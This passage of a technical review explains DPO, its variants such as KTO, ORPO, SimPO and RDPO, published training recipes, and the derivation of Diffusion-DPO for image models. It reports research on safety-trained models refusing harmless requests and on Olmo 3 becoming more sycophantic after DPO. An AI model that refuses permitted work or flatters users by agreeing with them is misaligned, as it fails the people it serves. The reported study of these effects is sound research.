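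Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this account incomplete. They took four models from before DPO and set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons were the main cause, changing those neurons alone should have produced most of the improvement. The table gives toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier from the one Lee and colleagues used:

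| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% or less in the other two models. The rest came from small shifts in a very large number of neurons. Yang and colleagues sorted these neurons into four groups by whether a neuron's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered the activation of neurons that pointed towards toxicity and raised it in those that pointed away.

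Changing all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two. But the groups contain only neurons whose contribution became less toxic, and the contribution of between 42% and 48% of all neurons became more toxic. Leaving those neurons out gives the edited models an advantage over DPO, so their low toxicity scores do not prove that the four groups fully explain what DPO does. The edited models' text also overlapped less with the original Wikipedia passages.

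Both studies found that DPO barely changes the model's parameters, which helps explain why safety training can be fragile. They examined DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF. Yang and colleagues think the changes are small because of the KL constraint, which RLHF also has. They also cite other work in which fine-tuning left most of a model's earlier abilities intact. RLHF probably suppresses toxic behaviour in a similar way.

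### Safe models that refuse too much

Preference training for safety can also go too far. Cherednichenko and Klypa tested this in 2026 on base models from eight families, most with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to follow instructions, then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, using DPO, IPO or SafeDPO. SafeDPO reverses a label when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, discards pairs in which both are unsafe, and adds a safety term to the margin.

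DPO and SafeDPO made the models most resistant to harmful requests, but the models also refused more harmless ones and gave generally worse answers. IPO largely avoided these side effects but improved safety only a little. Earlier, DPO on pairs of similar refusals had made chat models refuse less, so whether a model ends up refusing too much or too little depends heavily on the data and the starting model.

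Cherednichenko and Klypa propose a loss called Suan, which separates two things that DPO combines. One part weights each pair by how the policy itself ranks the two answers, so it concentrates on pairs still in the wrong order and largely ignores those already well separated. The other part penalises any change in either answer's probability relative to the reference model, including a fall in the preferred answer's probability. In their tests, Suan came close to DPO's safety without DPO's extra refusals or loss of quality. However, they tuned Suan's settings for these tests and used published defaults for the competing methods, so the comparison may favour Suan.

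They did not compare these methods with RLHF. The best evidence for that comparison comes from the SafeRLHF experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which PPO and iterative DPO produced equally safe models, but the PPO model was much more helpful. Developers using RLHF can also train a separate model to score harm and limit how much of it the policy may produce, which gives them direct control over the balance between helpfulness and safety. Without that limit, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary preferences will learn to give harmful answers if users prefer them, just as one trained with DPO does.

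## Which versions do language-model developers use, and for what?

Researchers have proposed dozens of versions of DPO that change its loss to address its problems, but the recipes that developers publish mostly stay close to the original. Developers have changed DPO's purpose more than its loss. It began as a way to teach a model what people like, and some developers now use it to improve reasoning, with pairs of responses that no person has compared.

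### What the main variants change

| Version | Change from DPO | Reference model? | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Scores each output separately against a shared baseline | Yes | Single outputs labelled good or bad |
| ORPO | Adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning | No | Pairs |
| SimPO | Uses the average log-probability per token and a target margin | No | Pairs |
| Length-normalised DPO | Divides each log-ratio by the output's length | Yes | Pairs |
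| Offset DPO and RDPO | Demand a wider margin when the preference is stronger | Yes | Pairs with scores |
| ML-RDPO | Also fits the margin to the difference in ratings | Yes | Pairs, at least some with ratings |

**KTO.** DPO needs two outputs for the same prompt, but users of a chatbot more often leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, can learn from those labels. A developer who has pairs can use KTO too, and *GPO* (2025) explains that each half of a pair then contributes its own term to the loss. With $\hat r$ as the implicit reward, the loss for one output is

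$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(z-\hat r) & \text{if the label is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\hat r-z) & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

The baseline z is β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Training pushes good outputs above this baseline and bad ones below it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind than the other. The method is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

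KTO also gives less weight than DPO to examples whose labels conflict strongly with the policy. In DPO, a pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95, close to the maximum. In KTO, the equivalent factor is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u is how far the output lies on the correct side of the baseline. This factor peaks at 0.25 when u is 0 and is only 0.045 when u is −3. Outputs that the policy places far on the wrong side therefore have little effect on KTO training. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but the model also learns little from correct labels on difficult examples.

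**ORPO.** Odds ratio preference optimisation (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) starts from a base model and does supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w \;-\; \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

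Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected outputs, each raised to the power 1/|y| to average over the output's |y| tokens. The first term trains the policy to imitate the preferred output. The second trains it to raise that output's odds relative to those of the rejected one, and λ sets the second term's weight.

Suppose both outputs in the original training pair have 30 tokens. Their log-probabilities of −40 and −55 then correspond to per-token probabilities of 0.26 and 0.16, or odds of 0.36 and 0.19. The second term, before multiplying by λ, is 0.43. Without the per-token average, using odds instead of probabilities would make no practical difference, because the probability of a whole text is so close to zero that its odds are almost equal to it.

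**SimPO.** Simple preference optimisation (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also drops the reference model, but it normally follows supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The target margin γ sets how far the preferred output should score above the rejected one. If β is 2 and γ is 1, the preferred output's average log-probability per token must be 0.5 higher than the rejected output's to reach the target.

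SimPO addresses the ranking problem from the previous section, where DPO's margin was 0.7 even though the policy gave the preferred answer a lower log-probability (−48) than the rejected one (−47). SimPO uses only the policy's own probabilities, so if both answers have 30 tokens, it treats this pair as wrongly ordered. The drawback is that the loss no longer depends on the starting model.

**Length-normalised DPO** keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the length of the output:

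$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In plain DPO, a small change in every token's probability adds up to a large implicit reward if the answer is long. Averaging over tokens removes that effect, but it also changes the scale of β. For answers of 200 tokens, a β of 20 in this loss has the same effect as 0.1 in plain DPO, so developers cannot use the same β for both.

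### Using the strength of a preference

A plain preference label shows which answer is better but not by how much. Many datasets contain more information, because an AI judge scored every answer before the scores were reduced to a winner and a loser.

Offset DPO, from Amini and colleagues, uses the scores to require a wider margin for stronger preferences. Its loss is −log σ(m − Δ), where m is the margin and Δ is an offset that grows with the difference in scores.

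Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive a loss of the same form from RLHF's objective. They add a multiple of the rating to the reward and repeat DPO's derivation, much as Park and colleagues did when they subtracted a penalty for length. The result, ratings DPO (RDPO), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta_{\hat r}\right)$$

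where $\Delta_{\hat r}$ is the rating of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and a smaller $\beta_1$ expresses more trust in the ratings. With β and $\beta_1$ both at 0.1, the offset equals the rating gap. A pair with a margin of 0.7 has a weight of 0.33 in plain DPO. In RDPO, its weight is 0.79 if the ratings differ by 2 and 0.45 if they differ by 0.5, so the policy learns more from clear differences.

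RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair. A second method, ML-RDPO, can also use pairs without one. It adds a squared error to DPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(m) + \frac{(\Delta_{\hat r} - m)^2}{2V}$$

V is the assumed variance of the rating gaps, and the second (rating) term applies only to pairs with ratings. Viano and colleagues set V to 1/100, which multiplies the squared error by 50. For most pairs, the rating term then outweighs the preference term when the margin differs from the rating gap by more than about 0.1, so at this setting ML-RDPO is close to plain regression on the ratings.

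In theory, ratings help most when one answer is far better than the other. About 99.3% of labellers choose the better answer when the true reward gap is 5, and about 99.9% do when it is 7. It takes hundreds of votes to distinguish these two cases, but a single accurate difference in ratings can be enough. In the known guarantees for DPO, the amount of data required grows exponentially as rewards become more extreme. Viano and colleagues prove that ML-RDPO avoids this growth.

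The team compared its methods with six others by training three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and testing each on two chat benchmarks. RDPO came first in three of the six tests and second or third in the rest. When the team introduced bad ratings by swapping the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO's results hardly changed at a $\beta_1$ of 1/10 but fell quickly at 1/40. The comparison probably favours the new methods, since the team tried five values of $\beta_1$ and of V on one of the models but used a standard β of 0.1 for DPO.

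### Do they beat a well-tuned DPO?

Papers that propose a variant usually report that it beats DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether such results hold when every method is tuned in the same way. They compared eight losses on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each.

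The eight methods performed similarly at summarising Reddit posts. Seven of them beat the dataset's own summaries in more than 90% of comparisons. DPO won 91.2% of its comparisons, and the best method won 92.6%. The eight also performed similarly when the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model for general chat.

The differences were larger with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO generally did better than APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT. The first four use pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two outputs' scores. The other four use pointwise losses, which have terms that push each output's score up or down separately. Methods that use log-ratios against a reference model did about as well as those that use odds, so the type of score mattered much less.

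Raising the implicit rewards of both outputs by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt, even when the model already ranks the outputs correctly. This would explain why the gap appeared only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, since the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and training with either loss achieves little on very hard ones. Controlled experiments supported this explanation, but the team presents it as a hypothesis.

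This suggests that one remedy for likelihood displacement has a drawback. Cal-DPO fixes the scale of the implicit rewards, which makes it pointwise. KTO's loss also scores outputs separately, so a developer who already has good pairs may get worse results by splitting them up for KTO, although the experiment did not include KTO.

No pairwise method was consistently best. ORPO was best overall on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On Mistral 7B, SimPO led on one benchmark and IPO on another. The gains over DPO were small and depended on the model. Because there were some gains, Gorbatovski and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that, after tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse.

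ORPO did well only after they removed its main selling point. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original ORPO, one stage from the base model | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then ORPO's full loss | 13.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 23.4% |

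Merging the two stages lowered the score by about 9 points. But the separate supervised stage can be short. In another experiment, each method needed only 5% to 10% of a dataset of about 208,000 conversations to reach at least 95% of its full-dataset score.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each loss and testing it on school mathematics problems. Models trained with DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

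In Li's experiment, ORPO averaged 4.1 percentage points more than DPO, and DPO-Positive 3.9 points more, but five noisy runs of each were too few to establish whether those differences were real. They were also too few to support Li's precise conclusion that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 percentage point.

Li also did not tune each variant individually, which may have hurt SimPO. Li set its β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, and at those values it reaches its target margin only when the averages differ by 5. A typical token of the preferred answer must then be about 150 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. Few pairs of sensible answers could satisfy this, so training keeps pushing the two averages apart. Yet with the same settings on a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO did best of the five offline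 methods Li tried, solving 85.8% of the problems against DPO's 83.9%. Part of that lead came from formatting answers as the automatic marker expected.

The choice of training method mattered mainly on the kind of problem the models had trained on. Across supervised fine-tuning, DPO, KTO, SimPO and a form of GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter models' scores differed by 19.3 points on those problems, but by only about half a point on a harder mathematics benchmark and on general reasoning.

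Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. Most of the evidence supports this view. Ivison and colleagues found that DPO's average score varied by almost 10 points between datasets, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found small and inconsistent differences among the pairwise losses. Even RDPO's gains come from extra information in the data, which plain DPO discards.

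### From human labels to AI labels

DPO's first popular success was Zephyr-β, a chatbot from October 2023. Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B followed, so by 2024 developers were using DPO or its variants on very large models. According to Lambert, DPO's main contribution was to let many more people experiment.

Few of these experiments needed new human judgements. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, contains answers from many models, rated by a strong language model, and most of the popular datasets for DPO now take their preferences from AI judges. As a judge, GPT-4 is known to favour long answers and answers that resemble its own, so the preferred answer in a pair is slightly more likely to come from an OpenAI model or one with a similar style.

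Tülu 3, released in November 2024, extended this method by including answers from the model being trained alongside those from other models. It also helped establish a training order that several later recipes share: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct.

### How Olmo 3 used DPO to improve reasoning

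*Olmo 3* (2025), in which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) describes its open models, gives the fullest account of a recent DPO stage. Ai2 used preference training to improve the reasoning of the Think versions, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Most developers of such models had skipped preference training, which they associated with tone and human values.

The starting point was a failure of imitation. After fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, many with reasoning written by other strong models, further training on answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made Olmo worse. The team then tried the same kind of answers as the preferred half of preference pairs:

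1. Ai2 chose 200,000 prompts. About a fifth concerned mathematics or coding, and the rest included general chat, science and safety.
2. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer to each prompt, with its reasoning, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. No judge compared the two, because the larger model is so much better overall.
3. The team filtered the preferred answers for problems such as mentions of the wrong developer. It left the rejected answers alone, since a mistake there might provide a useful contrast.
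4. Training made one pass over the data. The team tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and chose among the resulting models with benchmarks and informal conversations.

This recipe applies the delta learning hypothesis described earlier. It also suited the available models, because rating many models' answers in the style of UltraFeedback requires a varied pool, and few openly available models showed their reasoning.

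Developers had to tune the dataset size because too much preference training lowered performance. They also had to find the right stopping point by experiment, which fits the earlier evidence that DPO's loss is a poor guide to quality.

These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage, with averages calculated from all 17 benchmarks in the Olmo report:

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
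|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| **Average of all 17** | **62.2** | **64.3** | **67.1** |

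DPO raised 11 of the 17 scores and lowered six, for an average gain of 2.2 points. Reinforcement learning then added 2.8 points. Its larger average gain came entirely from the two instruction-following benchmarks, where a program can check each requirement and reward the model for meeting it. On the other 15, DPO added an average of 2.7 points and reinforcement learning added 1.4. These figures do not show which stage is more valuable, because reinforcement learning started from a model that DPO had already improved.

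### A side effect, and some doubts about the recipe

Ai2's Instruct models answer without a long chain of reasoning, so the team could draw on a wider range of models and add pairs judged by an AI model. The two kinds of pairs improved the models in complementary ways. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, 125,000 judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

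The same paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with what the user says instead of correcting it, more than doubled after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the judged pairs alone. A large and a small model differ in many ways besides the quality of their reasoning, and DPO can teach any consistent difference between them. A judge that compares individual answers has a chance to reject an agreeable but worse one.

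The pairing also seems less effective in other experiments. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B changed the average benchmark score by less than 1 point in each of several experiments, sometimes lowering it. The models trained included a version of Olmo 2 with only 1 billion parameters. Pairs from these two models therefore don't guarantee a large gain, and developers would need to test them on their own model.

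### Other recent recipes

Lambert describes three more recipes from the second half of 2025:

- **SmolLM3** (July 2025) used DPO on reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning. Its developers had independently settled on the same two Qwen3 models as Ai2 for the preferred and rejected answers.
- **LFM2** (November 2025), from Liquid AI, used length-normalised DPO, followed by a final round of RLVR. Its data were semi-online.
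- **Nemotron 3** (December 2025), from NVIDIA, combined DPO with binary classifier optimisation, which, like KTO, learns from separate good and bad labels. Both ran in a single offline stage, on answers that a generative reward model had scored.

Creating LFM2's data involves some of the sampling that DPO was meant to avoid, and creating Nemotron 3's involves a reward model, which DPO was also meant to avoid. Both recipes use DPO as one component of a larger system, whereas the original idea was to replace most of that system with a single loss.

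### Hosted fine-tuning

Companies can also pay a provider to adapt an existing model with DPO. Microsoft (2026) offers this through its Foundry service. The customer uploads a file in which each entry has a prompt, a preferred output and a non-preferred output, and the service trains the model.

Microsoft recommends DPO for adjusting tone or brand voice, making answers more helpful, reducing harmful output and improving summaries. For complex reasoning it suggests reinforcement fine-tuning, which needs problems and a grader instead of preference pairs. It rates DPO's computing needs as moderate, between those of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning.

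The example code makes three passes over the data with a batch size of one. Ai2 made a single pass and still found that stopping early mattered, so a customer with a large dataset has reason to compare the answers the model generates after each pass before accepting all three. The example data pair "The capital of France is Paris" with "I think it's London", which illustrates the format well but would teach a model little, since almost any current model already answers the question correctly.

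### A solid model, but not the best one?

In his 2026 course, Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, said that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it works particularly well in recipes like Olmo's, where the training data come from many teacher models, and may add less in cleaner ones. He expects developers with enough engineering resources to reach higher peak performance by other methods. He still recommends DPO or a similar algorithm, with synthetic preference data, for most people starting out.

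This is one researcher's judgement. The evidence that DPO has a lower ceiling is strongest when it trains on a fixed dataset. When it trained on newly generated answers, DPO roughly matched GRPO in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues.

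## How is the method carried over to diffusion models?

DPO's loss needs the probability of each output, which is easy to calculate for a text because only one series of token choices produces it. A diffusion model can produce the same image through countless series of partly random denoising steps. The image's probability is the total over all of them, which *PopAlign* (2024) calls infeasible to compute. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions calculating it instead by solving a differential equation. That takes a lot of computation for every image, and training through the whole series of steps can make gradients vanish or explode.

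Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, which adds noise to the two images in a preference pair and compares how well the policy and the reference model predict that noise. This avoids calculating the probability of an image. The derivation starts from the same objective as DPO for text, but also requires a bound and an approximation.

### How a diffusion model is trained

Papers on diffusion models write $c$ for the prompt and $x_0$ for the finished image, so in the formulas below $x$ no longer stands for the prompt. Training picks a random step $t$ between 1 and $T$, where $T$ is usually in the hundreds or around a thousand, and mixes noise into the image:

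$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for every number in the image. As $t$ increases, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, until $x_T$ is almost pure noise. Suppose one number in the image is 0.5, the noise there is −1, $\alpha_t$ is 0.8 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.6. The noisy value is then 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. Some models, including Stable Diffusion, add noise to a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels, which saves computation.

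The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the step and the prompt, and predicts the noise. Its training loss is the noise-prediction error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\Big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\Big]$$

If the network predicts −0.9 where the noise was −1, that entry adds 0.01 to the squared error.

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and works back to $x_0$. At each step it draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution, $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$. The predicted noise determines the mean, and the noise schedule determines the variance. The probability of a single step is therefore easy to calculate, even though the probability of the finished image is not, and Diffusion-DPO makes use of this.

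### Step 1: reward whole paths (exact)

A path, written $x_{0:T}$, is the full series of images from pure noise to the finished picture. Diffusion-DPO gives each path a reward, $R(c, x_{0:T})$, and defines a picture's reward as the average over the paths by which the model could have reached it. RLHF's objective becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(c, x_{0:T})\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\big]$$

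The penalty is stricter than before, because it covers changes in how the model reaches a picture as well as changes in which pictures it produces. The solution has the same form as in the language-model derivation:

$$p^*(x_{0:T}\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,\exp\big(R(c,x_{0:T})/\beta\big)$$

If the reward depends only on the finished picture, optimising over paths instead of pictures doesn't change the target. Adding up the optimal probabilities of all the paths that end in one picture gives the reference model's probability for that picture, times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by $Z$, which is the optimal policy from the original derivation.

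As before, rearranging the solution gives the reward as a log-ratio plus β log Z(c), and the second part cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two pictures for the same prompt. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

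where $w$ and $l$ again mark the preferred and rejected outputs, and the average is over the policy's possible paths to the two pictures.

The probability of a path is the probability of its starting noise multiplied by the probabilities of its steps. Both models start from the same kind of noise, so the first factor cancels and each log-ratio becomes a sum over steps:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}$$

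Every term in this sum is easy to calculate for a known path, but Lai and colleagues give three reasons why the loss is still impractical. First, the average covers only paths that end in a particular picture from the dataset, and there is no way to run the model from noise so that it ends at a chosen picture. Second, those paths depend on the parameters being trained, which makes the gradients noisy. Third, each pair of pictures requires 4,000 step probabilities (1,000 steps for each of two pictures under each of two models), and training must backpropagate through the half that come from the policy.

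### Step 2: let one random step stand for the path (an upper bound)

A sum of $T$ terms equals $T$ times their average. Training can therefore use one step chosen at random, multiplying the difference between the two pictures' log-ratios at that step by $T$. This gives the right margin on average.

The average loss from training on one random step is usually too high, because −log σ is convex (its graph curves upwards). For a convex function, the average of the losses is at least as large as the loss at the average margin (Jensen's inequality). Suppose a path has only two steps, with margins of 4 and 0 after multiplying by the number of steps. The true margin is their average, 2, which gives a loss of 0.13. Training on one random step gives a loss of 0.02 or 0.69 with equal probability, which averages 0.36.

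The one-step loss is therefore an upper bound on the path loss. Lowering it limits how high the path loss can be, but the two may have different minima. They are equal only when every step gives the same margin, so the bound favours policies that prefer the better picture equally at all noise levels, whereas the path loss depends only on the total margin across steps. The same inequality allows training to use one randomly drawn noisy image from a path instead of an average over many.

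*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets the term for each step as an implicit reward. On this reading, a single human judgement about a finished picture provides up to $T$ training signals, one for each noise level.

### Step 3: replace the model's paths with noised pictures (an approximation)

The loss still requires the noisy intermediate images that the policy would have produced while generating each picture in the dataset. Diffusion-DPO replaces them with images from the noising process used in ordinary training, which adds the amount of noise set for step $t$ to the finished picture. This takes one line of arithmetic and no image generation.

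After this replacement, the loss may no longer be an upper bound on the path loss from step 1. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) restates the derivation, applying Jensen's inequality first and then making the replacement, which it labels an approximation.

There are two reasons to expect the approximation to be reasonable for a well-trained model. A diffusion model learns to reverse the noising process, and if it learned this perfectly, its paths to a picture would have the same distribution as noised versions of that picture. The optimal policy would keep this property when the reward depends only on the finished picture, because such a reward changes how often each picture appears but not how the model reaches it. Neither reason applies to a policy partway through training, or to a picture that the model would almost never produce.

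Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* that the training signal comes entirely from finished pictures and does not reflect the steps the model takes when it generates a picture. Their method instead takes its targets from two denoising models, one representing preferred behaviour and the other rejected behaviour.

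### Step 4: turn probabilities into prediction errors (exact, then simplified)

Given a finished picture and a noisy version of it at step $t$, the noising process also gives a normal distribution for the slightly cleaner image at step $t-1$. Call this distribution $q$. The average log-ratio for the step is then a difference between two KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,p_\theta\big]$$

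It is positive when the policy's step is closer to $q$ than the reference model's step is.

For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. The mean of $q$ depends on the noise that was really added, and the mean of the model's step depends on the noise it predicted. The distance between the means is therefore proportional to the error in the prediction:

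$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,p_\theta\big] = \omega_t\,\lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

The weight $\omega_t$ depends only on the noise schedule. This conversion is exact if the policy and the reference model use the same fixed variance.

*Diffusion-RPO* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter derivation. It defines a reward for each step from the start and evaluates the step's probability at the mean of $q$ instead of averaging over $q$. This adds no further approximation, because the difference is a constant that is the same for both models and therefore cancels. For a single preference pair, the resulting loss is the same.

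The last simplification is to give every step the same weight $\omega_t$, as developers usually do in ordinary diffusion training and in this method. In the exact formula, $\omega_t$ varies with the signal-to-noise ratio, $\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$. Using equal weights changes how much each noise level contributes, so the loss differs slightly from the one in the derivation. *Linear-DPO* (2026) keeps a general weighting function in its statement of the loss.

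### The final loss

Write $e$ for a noise-prediction error, so that $e^w_\theta = \lVert\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c)\rVert^2$ is the policy's error on the preferred image. The other three errors follow the same pattern. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\,\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big]$$

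The average is over preference pairs, random steps and random noise. The first bracket is the change in error on the preferred image relative to the reference model, and the second is the same change for the rejected image. The minus sign inside σ is needed because a lower error corresponds to a higher probability. β sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to the reference model, $T$ makes up for using one step instead of all of them, and $\omega_t$ is the weight from step 4.

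Suppose that the combined coefficient, $\beta T\omega_t$, is 100 and that one pair looks like this at a randomly chosen step:

| | Preferred image | Rejected image |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Policy's error | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Change | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The margin is −100 × (−0.01 − 0.01) = 2, so the loss is −log σ(2) ≈ 0.13. As in DPO for text, the loss starts at 0.69 and can fall even if both errors rise.

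The code is almost the same as for a language model:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def diffusion_dpo_loss(err_w, err_l, ref_err_w, ref_err_l, coef=100.0):
    # Each input holds one noise-prediction error per pair.
    change_w = err_w - ref_err_w  # preferred image
    change_l = err_l - ref_err_l  # rejected image
    return -F.logsigmoid(-coef * (change_w - change_l)).mean()
```

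One training update needs four predictions per pair, since the policy and the reference model each predict the noise in both images. Both images are always at the same step $t$, but the noise added to them may be shared or separate. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add the same noise to both images. Lai and colleagues do the same and say that this reduces random variation. Kim and colleagues write the loss with separate noise for each image.

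The gradient again consists of two opposite pushes with a shared weight. The push on the preferred image is the same as in ordinary diffusion training, and the push on the rejected image is ordinary training in reverse. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12.

The weight comes from the log-sigmoid, which some summaries of the method leave out. Lai and colleagues end their derivation with a simplified loss that is just the weighted difference between the two changes in error. A noise-prediction error has no upper limit, so this loss could keep falling indefinitely as the predictions for rejected images got worse.

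One practical difference from DPO for text is that a developer can't store the reference model's results before training. The model's errors depend on the random step and noise, which change every time a pair comes up, so it normally has to keep running throughout training.

The other difference is that values of β are hard to compare between papers. Kim and colleagues fold $T$ and the weight into β, and Gu and colleagues do the same but halve the result. The scale also depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared errors over all the numbers in an image. For an image represented by 16,000 numbers, a coefficient of 100 on the average has the same effect as 0.00625 on the sum.

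### D3PO: every denoising step as a decision

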